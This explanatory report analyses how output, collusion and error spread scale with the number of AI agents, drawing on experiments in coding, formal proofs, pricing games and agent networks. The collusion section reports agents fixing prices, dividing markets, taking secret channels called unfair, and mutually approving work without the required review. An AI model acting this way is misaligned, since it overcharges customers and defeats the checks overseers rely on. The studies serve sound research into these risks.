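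The share of proposed changes that ended up in the game fell as groups grew, most steeply for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents running these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, or 11 to 12 per agent, but completed few of them. Many changes conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

Merged work can grow sublinearly even when proposals grow linearly, if larger groups accept a smaller share of proposals. Suppose each agent proposes ten changes, and a group of ten agents merges 90 per cent of them while a group of 80 merges 20 per cent. Merged changes then rise from 90 to 160 while the number of agents rises eightfold, so β is about 0.28. Counting proposals instead would give a β of 1.

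Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes even in large groups, largely because their agents worked on separate parts of the program. Anthropic measured how much of the content in each agent's files other agents had written, and the typical share for these models was very low. Working separately avoids conflicts but gives up most of what agents might gain from interacting. Without that interaction, their total output can at best grow in proportion to their number. Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes.

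The games still weren't good. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their interfaces were hard to understand. More merged code is therefore weak evidence of more useful work.

Similar agents also tend to repeat each other's work. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which produces realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could communicate, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

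### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematical proofs are easier to judge, because a computer can check whether each step follows. In August 2026, dozens of agents at Anthropic began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they finished in 11 days after writing about 6 billion output tokens and 13 million lines of code. According to Martin, a second team, this one with 1,000 agents, later finished the translation in 28.7 hours, using a third of the tokens and producing a proof one seventh as long.

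Neither the speed nor the token use of these two runs isolates the effect of team size, because much else changed between them. The larger team worked 9.2 times as fast. If "dozens" means between 24 and 90 agents, it had 11 to 42 times as many members, so speed would have grown more slowly than the team, with an exponent between 0.6 and 0.9. Tokens per proof fell by two thirds, which looks like a threefold gain in efficiency.

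| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Supplied at the start | the theorem, existing libraries and parts of earlier projects | 60 statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas proved in the first run |
| Organisation | Prove2Me, a platform for formal proofs | one lead, 999 helpers and a shared database |
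| Human guidance | occasional | none during the run |

The newer model and the supplied lemmas would have helped the second team whatever its size. Working without the specialised platform and human guidance probably made its task harder. Two runs are too few to separate these influences from the effect of having more agents.

Even within the first run, daily output rose for reasons other than team size. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records about 2,100 proved theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end. The agents proved roughly 1,000 theorems a day at first and about 4,000 a day in the second half. Later theorems could build on earlier ones, and some may have been easier. Comparing a long run with a short one would mix this change over time with any effect of team size.

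The first run also shows how much success depends on how agents track shared work. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, which maintains a graph linking each theorem to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could use the graph to find statements that were ready to prove. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early.

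Hardware can limit a team of agents regardless of how the agents interact. When Martin and his co-workers ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Tests of that setup alone could have suggested that teams of 100 don't work. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed the limit and made a team of 1,000 possible.

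To measure the exponent relating output to team size, an experiment would give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same 60 statements to prove, with the same model and token budget per agent. It would repeat the test several times at each size and count the statements proved by a fixed deadline, since one completed proof is only a single success.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In the largest run with published figures for agents, time and tokens, OpenAI's agents proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents found the argument 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

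The closest thing to a smaller team in this project was a group of nearly 100 agents that worked on a different problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. In about 50 hours, they proved that these equations can break down too. That took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. The difference reflects the difficulty of the problems as well as the size of the groups, so it doesn't show that agents in the larger group were less productive.

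OpenAI also changed the conditions during the run. It had assigned some groups of agents to prove that motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. After the success with the Euler equations, it moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available, and used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received such ideas.

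Human mathematicians had supplied much of the strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their method required an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the agents had to overcome that obstacle because the prize problem demands a smooth one. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on the same question with other AI models, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to theirs.

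The run shows most clearly that a large team can save time. At the same pace, one agent would need about a century to work 880,000 hours, which is too long to be practical even if it could eventually find the result. But a lone agent might need less time, because many of the 10,000 agents probably followed dead ends or repeated each other's work. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, but that figure is little help in judging efficiency without a cheaper attempt for comparison.

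A very large group can succeed where smaller ones fail even without superlinear growth or communication between agents. Suppose that one agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. A hundred agents working separately then have a chance of about 1 per cent, and 10,000 have a chance of about 63 per cent. Only the larger group is likely to succeed, but the chance of success grows slightly more slowly than the number of agents (β is about 0.9).

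Communication could still have been decisive, by letting agents build on partial results that none would have assembled alone. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, about one for every 48,000 output tokens. To find out whether those messages mattered, OpenAI would have to run 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate, with the same model, starting material and number of tokens, and see whether any found a proof.

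## Does collusion increase as more agents compete?

Unlike agents that prove a theorem together, agents that set prices for rival shops have different goals, and what they gain by cooperating comes mostly from their customers. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. The competitive level is the price at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone.

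### The repeated pricing game

Suppose N sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers always choose the cheapest. If every seller charges the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit M, and each earns M/N per period. A seller that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost M for one period. The others then notice and permanently cut their prices to cost, so nobody makes a profit after that.

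The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this one's. Keeping the high price for ever is worth M/N + δM/N + δ²M/N and so on, which adds up to (M/N)/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth M. Sellers therefore keep the high price if

(M/N)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Each additional seller reduces everyone's share of the monopoly profit but leaves the reward for undercutting unchanged, so larger groups must be more patient to sustain collusion.

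Even when sellers are patient enough to collude, they may not. Competitive pricing is stable at every value of δ because no seller gains by raising its price alone. Sellers who want a higher price must also settle on one without discussing it. The patience condition may also do little to limit how many software sellers can collude. It is equivalent to a limit of 1/(1 − δ) sellers. If sellers discount the future at 5 per cent a year and change prices once a year, the limit is 21. If they change prices daily, δ per period is about 0.99987 and the limit is about 7,500.

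Collusion among people breaks down in much smaller groups. In *Two are few and four are many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler ran experimental markets with two to five participants, who chose how much to produce rather than what price to charge. Pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three produced about the competitive amount, and groups of four or five never colluded.

### Two to five AI sellers

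*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with AI agents that set prices. All the agents used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. Each unit cost a seller $1. In every round, an agent received its own earlier plan and up to 100 rounds of history, including its sales, its profits and its rivals' prices. It didn't know how demand depended on price and couldn't send messages. The instructions set δ at 0.95.

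A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each market size ten times. As a check, they told two agents to ignore future rounds (δ = 0), and their prices settled at $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

| Sellers | Rounds to converge | Final price | Rise over $1.47 | Competitive price for this many sellers | Rise over that price |
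|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | did not converge | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues calculate the rises of 22, 36, 11 and 3 per cent by comparing every price with $1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns correct for this, using the same demand equations solved for each number of sellers. By this measure, four sellers raised prices as much as two did, and five still charged about 15 per cent more than the competitive price. The five-seller figure is based on the lowest of the five final prices, so the average was probably higher. Collusion still weakened beyond three sellers, but less than the published percentages suggest.

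The five sellers were patient enough to collude but seem to have failed to settle on a common price. A δ of 0.95 is enough to sustain collusion among up to 20 sellers of identical products. The requirement is even weaker in this market because some buyers stay with a more expensive seller, so undercutting wins fewer customers. Five sellers need a δ of only about 0.6 to sustain the full monopoly price. The agents' written reasons also fit a failure to agree on a price. Groups of three wrote about keeping in line with the others at $2.00, while groups of five wrote about the risk of being undercut.

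Convergence is slower partly because of how the test defines it. The highest and lowest prices must be within 5 per cent of each other, which is less likely with five sellers than with two, even if each seller's price varies by the same amount.

The peak at three is harder to explain. In this demand model, the most profitable common price rises from $1.92 with two sellers to $2.00 with three, because a wider choice keeps more buyers in the market. But that is only a 4 per cent rise, and the price the agents charged rose by 11 per cent. Three sellers may also have found $2.00 easier to agree on because it is a round number, but the experiment didn't test this.

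Other models show no such peak. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared two and three sellers in the same kind of market over 300 rounds, measuring how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. With a third seller, this share fell from 98 to 36 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 56 to 27 per cent for GPT-5, and from 37 to about 19 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each three-seller average comes from only six runs, some of which differed widely, but the share fell for all three models. The peak that Keppo and colleagues found is therefore probably specific to the model and instructions they used.

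Collusion can still occur with four sellers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), markets of four Claude Haiku 4.5 agents captured 79 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 per cent for a DeepSeek model. Agents running GPT-5 nano earned less than the competitive profit, mostly because their prices drifted so high that buyers left. The share for Claude Haiku 4.5 was about four times what it captured with three sellers in Lee and Park's experiment. However, the two experiments used different instructions, which may matter more than the extra seller.

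Five agents may also collude when they choose quantities. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), two equal firms run by GPT-4 raised average prices 10 to more than 80 per cent above the competitive level. With five firms, the rise was 12 to 32 per cent, but these firms also differed in size, with market shares from 35 to 5 per cent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of number. The four largest held back production, while the smallest produced more than its competitive amount and profited from the high price the others maintained.

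### Public signals and private messages

Agents can settle on a price more easily when they can talk to each other. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where they all paid the same wholesale price and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, so the collusion was no longer tacit. One agent also offered to "coordinate who covers which niches", which would let each seller avoid competing with the others.

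Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence, since competing sellers of the same product also end up with equal prices. Prices well above the competitive level would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report that comparison. It varied the number of agents but gives no results by group size, so the experiment can't show whether eight agents colluded less than three.

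Experiments on other forms of collusion have kept the group size fixed. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's code. A rule required each agent to read the full record of its partner's work before approving it, but their messages were too short to carry the record. Rewards favoured approval, and pairs learned to approve each other's work without reading the full record. They colluded against a rule rather than against customers, and the work they approved was often sound.

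Cahyono then replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent. While the reward continued, mutual approval returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with a GPT-6 model, all 15 with a DeepSeek model and 13 of 15 with a Gemini model. For two fresh agents, the figures were 2, 15 and 4 out of 15. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model. If the same happens in larger groups, one experienced member could restart collusion after others leave. However, when the reward stopped, the newcomers never joined in, and erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion.

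Two agents in a larger group can collude against the rest. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games a secret message channel or secret strategic hints to share with one partner. The offer described the tools as unfair to the other players, yet ten of twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused when the tools were described as unfair but often accepted them when the wording was neutral. In the games run with smaller models, partners coordinated against the other two players and rewards became less equal.

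An alliance also needed the partner's consent. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but its alliances formed in only 30 per cent of cases for the message channel and 3 per cent for the hints, mostly because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. Among N agents, the number of alliances would grow roughly as N² if every pair had the same chance of forming one, but only linearly if each agent took just one partner, since there could then be at most N/2 alliances. An experiment with four players can't distinguish these cases.

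Firms can also collude by dividing a market, even if they can't talk. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied two firms that each chose how much of two products to make. Without regulation, severe collusion occurred in half of 90 runs, with firms specialising in different products. A written ban made no reliable difference, but enforced penalties reduced severe collusion to 5.6 per cent of runs. The study did not test more than two firms. Dividing a market might work better in larger groups than setting a common price, because sellers don't need to agree on a price and any sale in another seller's territory is an obvious breach.

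### Mixed groups of sellers

Sellers in real markets are likely to differ in kind as well as number. Keppo and colleagues changed one seller at a time in their two-seller market. The table includes Q-learning, an older method in which software learns by trial and error how profitable each price is.

| Two sellers | Rise over the competitive price |
|---|---|
| Both patient, same model and data | 22% |
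| A 32-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model | 21% |
| One patient, one concerned only with the current round | 10% |
| One unable to see its rival's prices | 7% |
| One using Q-learning that continues to learn | 8% |
| One using Q-learning with fixed rules | 2% |

Two models of different sizes took more than twice as long to converge as two identical ones, but ended at almost the same price. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one learned to follow. Pairs with a Q-learning seller never converged, because that seller kept changing its price and didn't respond to the other seller's attempts to keep prices high.

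Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience themselves disrupt collusion, but impatience alone may explain their figures. Two patient sellers raised prices by 22 per cent, two impatient ones by about zero, and a mixed pair by 10 per cent, which is close to the average of the other two results. The result for unequal data has a similar weakness, since the researchers didn't test a pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices. The test also included only two sellers, so it can't show whether differences disrupt collusion more in larger groups.

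Lee's four-seller markets are a more direct test of diversity among models. Groups with more than one model captured 31 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and groups with a single model captured 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Which models were combined mattered more. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92 per cent, more than four Gemini or four Claude agents did. Gemini opened and settled at higher prices than any other model, which seems to have pulled prices up in these markets. Groups of four different models captured only 2 per cent, which supports the idea that diversity hinders collusion, but the evidence is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of combinations tested.

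### What could reverse the decline

If larger groups fail to collude mainly because they can't agree on a price, then anything that gives them a common price could let many sellers collude. Using the same model may do this. In Lee's experiment, every Claude agent opened at exactly 2.50 and every Gemini agent at exactly 3.00, in 220 cases each. A thousand copies of either model would probably also open at the same price without communicating.

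Similarity can also make sellers fail together. In 4 of 20 markets with only Gemini agents, the price stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. Anthropic also tested a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all are worse off if everyone does. Although the agents could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

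If ten sellers let one shared service set their prices, and none overrides it, the market has only one decision-maker. N is then effectively 1 in the condition for collusion, so collusion requires no patience. Services that only recommend prices have a weaker effect, but they can still pool information that rivals would otherwise keep private. Keppo and colleagues cite the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing software.

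A service could also improve the instructions it gives to all its clients. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had a language model revise the shared instructions of two pricing agents after each set of simulated markets. After three revisions, each agent's profit was closer to the monopoly level, though their total profit had not changed significantly. The revised instructions also produced steady collusion in markets that the model hadn't used for its revisions. Tian tested only pairs of agents, but a service with 1,000 clients could give all of them the same instructions at little extra cost.

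Cheap monitoring would help in another way. Keppo and colleagues extend the repeated game to a market in which rivals detect undercutting only with probability ρ. For N sellers of identical products, their reasoning gives

δ ≥ (N − 1)/(N − 1 + ρ)

With ten sellers, the required δ is 0.9 if rivals always notice undercutting but about 0.99 if they notice it one time in ten. Watching more rivals normally takes more effort, so ρ may fall as the number of sellers grows. Software that reads a public price list could keep ρ near 1 with any number of sellers. But buyers can use the same list to find the cheapest seller, which increases the reward for undercutting.

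### One market or many

The total harm from collusion can rise even if each market becomes more competitive. Suppose 1,000 pricing agents work in 500 markets, each with two sellers and the same number of buyers. If another 1,000 agents enter 500 new markets of the same kind, the total overcharge doubles because twice as many buyers are paying too much, although no market has become more collusive. The exponent β is 1 in this case.

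If the new agents instead join the existing markets, each market has four sellers. At the prices Keppo and colleagues observed, the overcharge per unit, measured against the competitive price for each number of sellers, falls only from $0.33 to $0.30. The total overcharge therefore stays roughly the same while the number of agents doubles, so β is near 0. With five sellers in each market, the overcharge per unit falls to about $0.20, and β is negative.

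Adding agents could also create narrower markets with fewer sellers in each, for example if agents make it cheap to offer specialised products. The total overcharge could then grow faster than the number of agents. Estimating how collusion grows therefore requires measuring both how the number of markets changes as the number of agents grows and how the overcharge changes with the number of sellers in each market.

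Separate markets are also not independent if their sellers use the same model. An update that made the model more likely to match high prices could raise prices in all 500 markets at once, even if the number of agents and the links between them stayed the same.

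## Do errors spread further in larger and more connected groups?

An error cascade is the spread of one agent's mistake to others that accept and repeat it. For example, one agent may mistakenly write that a database has moved, a second may put the wrong address in its code, and a third may copy that code. This doesn't require the agents to cooperate, unlike collusion, which gets harder as sellers join a market because all of them have to keep to the same price.

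### The threshold for spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a cascade much as epidemiologists model a disease. The transmission rate, τ, is the chance per step that an error passes along one link. The correction rate, r, is the chance per step that an agent holding the error drops it. If agent i holds the error with probability s_i at one step, its probability at the next step is

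(1 − r)s_i + (1 − s_i)[1 − ∏(1 − τs_j)]

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that already holds the error and fails to drop it. The second covers an agent that picks it up from at least one of the others.

While few agents hold the error, the term in square brackets is close to τ times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. The expected number of holders then multiplies at each step by about

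1 − r + τρ(A)

Here A is the table of links, with a 1 where one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue. The error grows at first if τρ(A) exceeds r.

The eigenvalue ρ(A) measures how well a network sustains spread. Suppose one agent starts with the number 1 and the rest with 0, and at each step every agent's number becomes the sum of its neighbours' numbers. In the long run, the numbers grow by an average factor of ρ(A) per step. If every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) is k. In a star where the hub starts with 1, each of the other N − 1 agents has 1 after one step, and the hub has N − 1 after two. The hub's number grows by a factor of N − 1 every two steps, so ρ(A) is √(N − 1).

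Take τ = 0.05 and r = 0.3, so that ρ(A) must exceed 6 for an error to grow.

| Topology | ρ(A) | An error grows at first if |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with everyone | N − 1 | the group has more than 7 agents |
| Star | √(N − 1) | the group has more than 37 agents |
| Ring | 2 | never |
| k contacts for every agent | k | k is above 6 |
| Tree with b subordinates per manager | below 2√b | never, if b is 9 or less |

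Adding agents pushes a star or a fully connected group over the threshold. In a ring, or any other network where the number of links per agent stays the same, adding agents doesn't affect whether an error grows. Only more links per agent, a higher τ or a lower r can push such a network over the threshold.

The threshold describes an average, so a single error can still die out by chance even above it. In a fully connected group of eight, the first agent with the error passes it to an average of 0.35 others per step and has a 30 per cent chance of dropping it, so many cascades end almost at once. The model treats each link as a separate chance to pass the error on, and leaves out any extra influence from a majority that already believes it.

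### How the total grows with the group

One cascade can reach at most N agents. The table uses the same τ and r in a fully connected group. It shows the model's steady state, in which agents pick up the error as fast as others drop it. The last column gives β, calculated from each row and the one above it.

| Agents | Share holding the error | Number holding it | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 0 | |
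| 10 | 29% | 3 | |
| 20 | 59% | 12 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 77% | 77 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 77% | 769 | 1.0 |

The number of agents holding the error grows steeply just above the threshold and linearly once their share of the group stops rising. That share can't exceed 1/(1 + r), or 77 per cent, because some agents are always dropping the error.

Larger groups also start more errors. Suppose each agent starts e errors a day, so that the group starts eN, and each error reaches a fixed share f of the group, or fN agents. The number of agent-error pairs, which counts each agent once for every error it picks up, is then

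eN × fN = efN²

Below the threshold, an error reaches an average of m agents, where m doesn't depend on the size of the group. The number of pairs is then emN, so the exponent is 1, compared with 2 above the threshold.

For example, suppose each agent starts one error every ten days and each error reaches 77 per cent of the group. If we count each time an agent picks up an error, the total is 770 a day for 100 agents and 77,000 a day for 1,000 agents. Each agent picks up about 8 errors a day in the smaller group and 77 in the larger one. If each error reached only two agents, the daily totals would be 20 and 200.

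The exponent reaches 2 only if errors have time to spread. In a network where every agent has ten contacts, the number of agents holding an error grows by at most 20 per cent per step, so an error needs at least 34 steps to spread from one agent to 500, and many tasks would end before then. The share f may also fall as groups grow. A mistake about one software library matters only to agents that use it, and a group of 1,000 probably divides into more specialised teams than a group of 20. If f fell as N^(−0.5), the exponent would be 1.5.

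### Tests with three to five agents

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. They gave one agent a meaningless codeword and counted any other agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword.

| Topology | τ | r | Final share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
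| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Everyone with everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

No agent would produce a codeword without receiving it, so its spread is good evidence of transmission. But agents had no reason to drop it, which makes it a poor test of correction. With the values for the fully connected group, an error grows whenever ρ(A) exceeds 0.07. Two agents that read each other already have a ρ(A) of 1, and testing groups this far above the threshold can't establish where it lies.

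In a more realistic test, the researchers placed an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. They tested six widely used multi-agent frameworks, each running three or four agents. Every agent adopted the notice in five frameworks, and 89 per cent did in the sixth, even though some groups included a reviewer. These figures come from following one error from agent to agent, unlike the error factors of 17.2 and 4.4 that Kim and colleagues reported.

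In the two frameworks organised as stars, an error that began at the hub reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 10 per cent of agents in one framework and 16 per cent in the other. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim into a message, it seldom affected the final result. But when they presented it as company policy or something an administrator had verified, it affected 85 to 100 per cent of results in five frameworks and 32 to 52 per cent in the sixth. The transmission rate therefore depends on the message as well as on the model and the network.

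An error can spread widely even in a group below the threshold. In the one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0 because an error that moves only forward never returns to an earlier agent, yet the codeword reached 92 per cent of the group. Any other network without loops also has a ρ(A) of 0, including a long line in which each agent reads the output of all earlier agents. Later agents in that line meet the error many times, and nearly all may adopt it. It is also possible for a group to be above the threshold and see little spread. When Xie and colleagues added checks on messages in a star, τ fell from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share infected fell from 80 to 18 per cent. By their fitted values the group was still above the threshold, but the run ended before the error could spread far.

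Errors seem to spread less easily when agents argue about an answer. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports debates among three agents, one of which had received false information. In each round, agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent switched to its answer 22 to 34 per cent of the time. They switched to an uninformed agent's answer 39 to 54 per cent of the time. The agents may therefore have been able to tell some bad arguments from good ones, though most of these differences could be due to chance.

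Xie and colleagues tested only groups of three to five agents. Their experiments support the idea that errors spread through links between agents, but don't measure how the damage changes as a group grows from 10 agents to 1,000.

### Enough links for a vote

Removing links slows the spread of errors, but it also means agents see fewer other opinions. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) combines the two effects. In its benchmark, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its k contacts. If the answers are independent and each is right more than half the time, more contacts make the majority more reliable. Reaching a target reliability therefore requires a minimum k, while keeping errors from growing limits k to a maximum of r/τ in the notation used here.

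In the paper's example, 32 agents are each right 65 per cent of the time. For the majority to be right 90 per cent of the time, every agent needs at least 16 contacts.

| r/τ | Degrees that satisfy both conditions |
|---|---|
| 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 12.5 | none |

With r/τ at 6, as in the earlier example, each agent could have at most five contacts, and the majority would be right only 76 per cent of the time.

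These limits assume that adding a link doesn't weaken the existing ones. If each sender instead divides a fixed message budget B among its k recipients, τ becomes B/k, so τk is always B. An error then grows if B exceeds r, regardless of the number of contacts. Niu and colleagues prove this for every topology in which each agent sends to at least one other agent and all agents are equally susceptible.

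Which assumption fits depends on how agents communicate. A post on a shared board can reach every reader at full strength, while separate messages each take time to write. In the Avalon-M1 teams, each pair exchanged less text as the team grew, which suggests a case between the two assumptions. Growth as N² would still be possible with a fixed budget. Extra links couldn't push a group over the threshold, but if B exceeded r, errors could still reach a fixed share of the agents in a group of any size.

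Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations with 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents spread the error. With fixed exposure per link and r/τ of 25, the chance of an outbreak rose from 4.6 per cent at 16 contacts per agent to 19.6 per cent at 30. The theoretical threshold is 25 contacts, but in such a small group the chance rises gradually instead of jumping. With a fixed budget, the threshold no longer depended on the number of contacts, but that number still affected how far each cascade went. The chance of an outbreak in the most susceptible groups still varied between 16 and 28 per cent.

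They also ran an experiment with six grok-4.3 agents, connected in one of three ways: in a ring, to four others each, or all to each other. One agent held a false answer to an invented question. Each of the others had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and saw the false answer with a stated reliability of 0.80.

| Contacts per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error, on average | Share of the other five agents eventually infected |
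|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

With more contacts, more agents adopted the error immediately, but the final share stopped rising after four contacts. The response to density was not smooth, and no intermediate density was best. The experiment's design largely determined this result. The agents followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so only the two whose private sources had reliabilities below 0.80 could adopt the error. Once both were exposed to it, adding links could not spread it further.

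Niu and colleagues cite better evidence for a moderate level of connectivity. In experiments by Shen and colleagues (2025), moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while still passing on useful information.

### Chains of agents

In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one produced. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the simplest case. If each of N steps has an independent chance ε of going wrong, and one wrong step spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is

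(1 − ε)^N

If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of no errors is about 90 per cent after 10 steps, 37 per cent after 100 and less than 0.01 per cent after 1,000.

Errors may also make later errors more likely. In tests of long answers by single models, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that each new item was less likely to be right when more of the earlier items were wrong. Reasoning models showed the same pattern, although coding tasks were less affected. This effect doesn't change the chance that a chain has no mistakes, because it starts only after the first one, but a chain that fails will contain more mistakes than the formula's constant ε implies.

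Checking every step before the next begins can prevent this decay. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that when independent samples vote on each step, the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length, provided the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the correct answer leads by 50 percentage points and there are up to ten wrong alternatives, 111 votes per step are enough to give a chain of 1,000 steps at least a 99 per cent chance of success, and 166 are enough for a million steps.

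*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied a similar method, sampling answers to each step until one is k votes ahead. If one sample in ten is wrong and all wrong samples agree, the wrong answer wins a step with a probability of about (1/9)^k. Requiring a lead of nine votes then gives a 99.7 per cent chance of a million correct steps in a row. But if the model usually gets a particular step wrong, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

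Agents in ordinary chains revise each other's work without a vote. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored unsupported claims from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.35 in chains of two and from 0.42 to 0.27 in chains of three. Of the changes to individual claims as they passed from one agent to the next, 54.6 per cent corrected or weakened an error, 7.3 per cent made an error worse, and 15.2 per cent deleted material or overcorrected it.

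The order of the models, rather than the length of the chain, may explain much of this decline in errors. The averages Jamshidi and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third, since, for instance, Llama's average over the whole experiment is identical to the average for third agents. A model that makes fewer unsupported claims would lower the score at the end of the chain even if the earlier agents' output had no effect on it. Having one model revise its own answer lowered the score from 0.418 to 0.371, about a third of the decline in the longer chains.

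Accuracy also fell in the chains of three, from 78.9 to 76.9 per cent. The later agents removed some true statements along with the false ones, so a lower error score didn't mean a more accurate answer.

Other experiments suggest why agents fail to correct the errors they receive. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), agents had enough evidence to reject a wrong answer from the previous agent. Some quoted that evidence correctly while reasoning and then adopted the wrong answer anyway. Giving later agents more evidence may therefore do little to raise r.

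A second agent can still be better placed than the first to catch the first agent's errors. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models often catch errors in text from outside but miss identical ones in their own reasoning. Whether they catch an error depends more on how the software labels the text than on what the text claims. However, the researchers counted a correction only when an agent named and rejected the error, and agents often reached the right answer without mentioning it. In a group, such a silent correction could leave the error in the shared record for other agents to find.

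### Trees of agents

Trees can divide work or repeat it, and depth has different effects in each case. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models trees that divide it. Agents at the bottom collect different findings, and each level summarises what it receives for the level above. With N findings and d levels of summary, the agent at the top reads only N^(1/d) items. If each item is wrong with probability ε, the chance that it reads no errors is

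(1 − ε)^(N^(1/d))

Adding levels also loses findings. In records of research agents, He found that an agent used a lone search result in its next turn only 57 per cent of the time, and that about one instruction in sixteen between agents went off target. Together, these rates imply that each extra level loses about 46 per cent of the findings. The table shows the trade-off for 10,000 findings and an ε of 2 per cent.

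| Levels of summary | Items the top agent reads | Chance that none is wrong | Findings kept, relative to one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | almost 0% | 100% |
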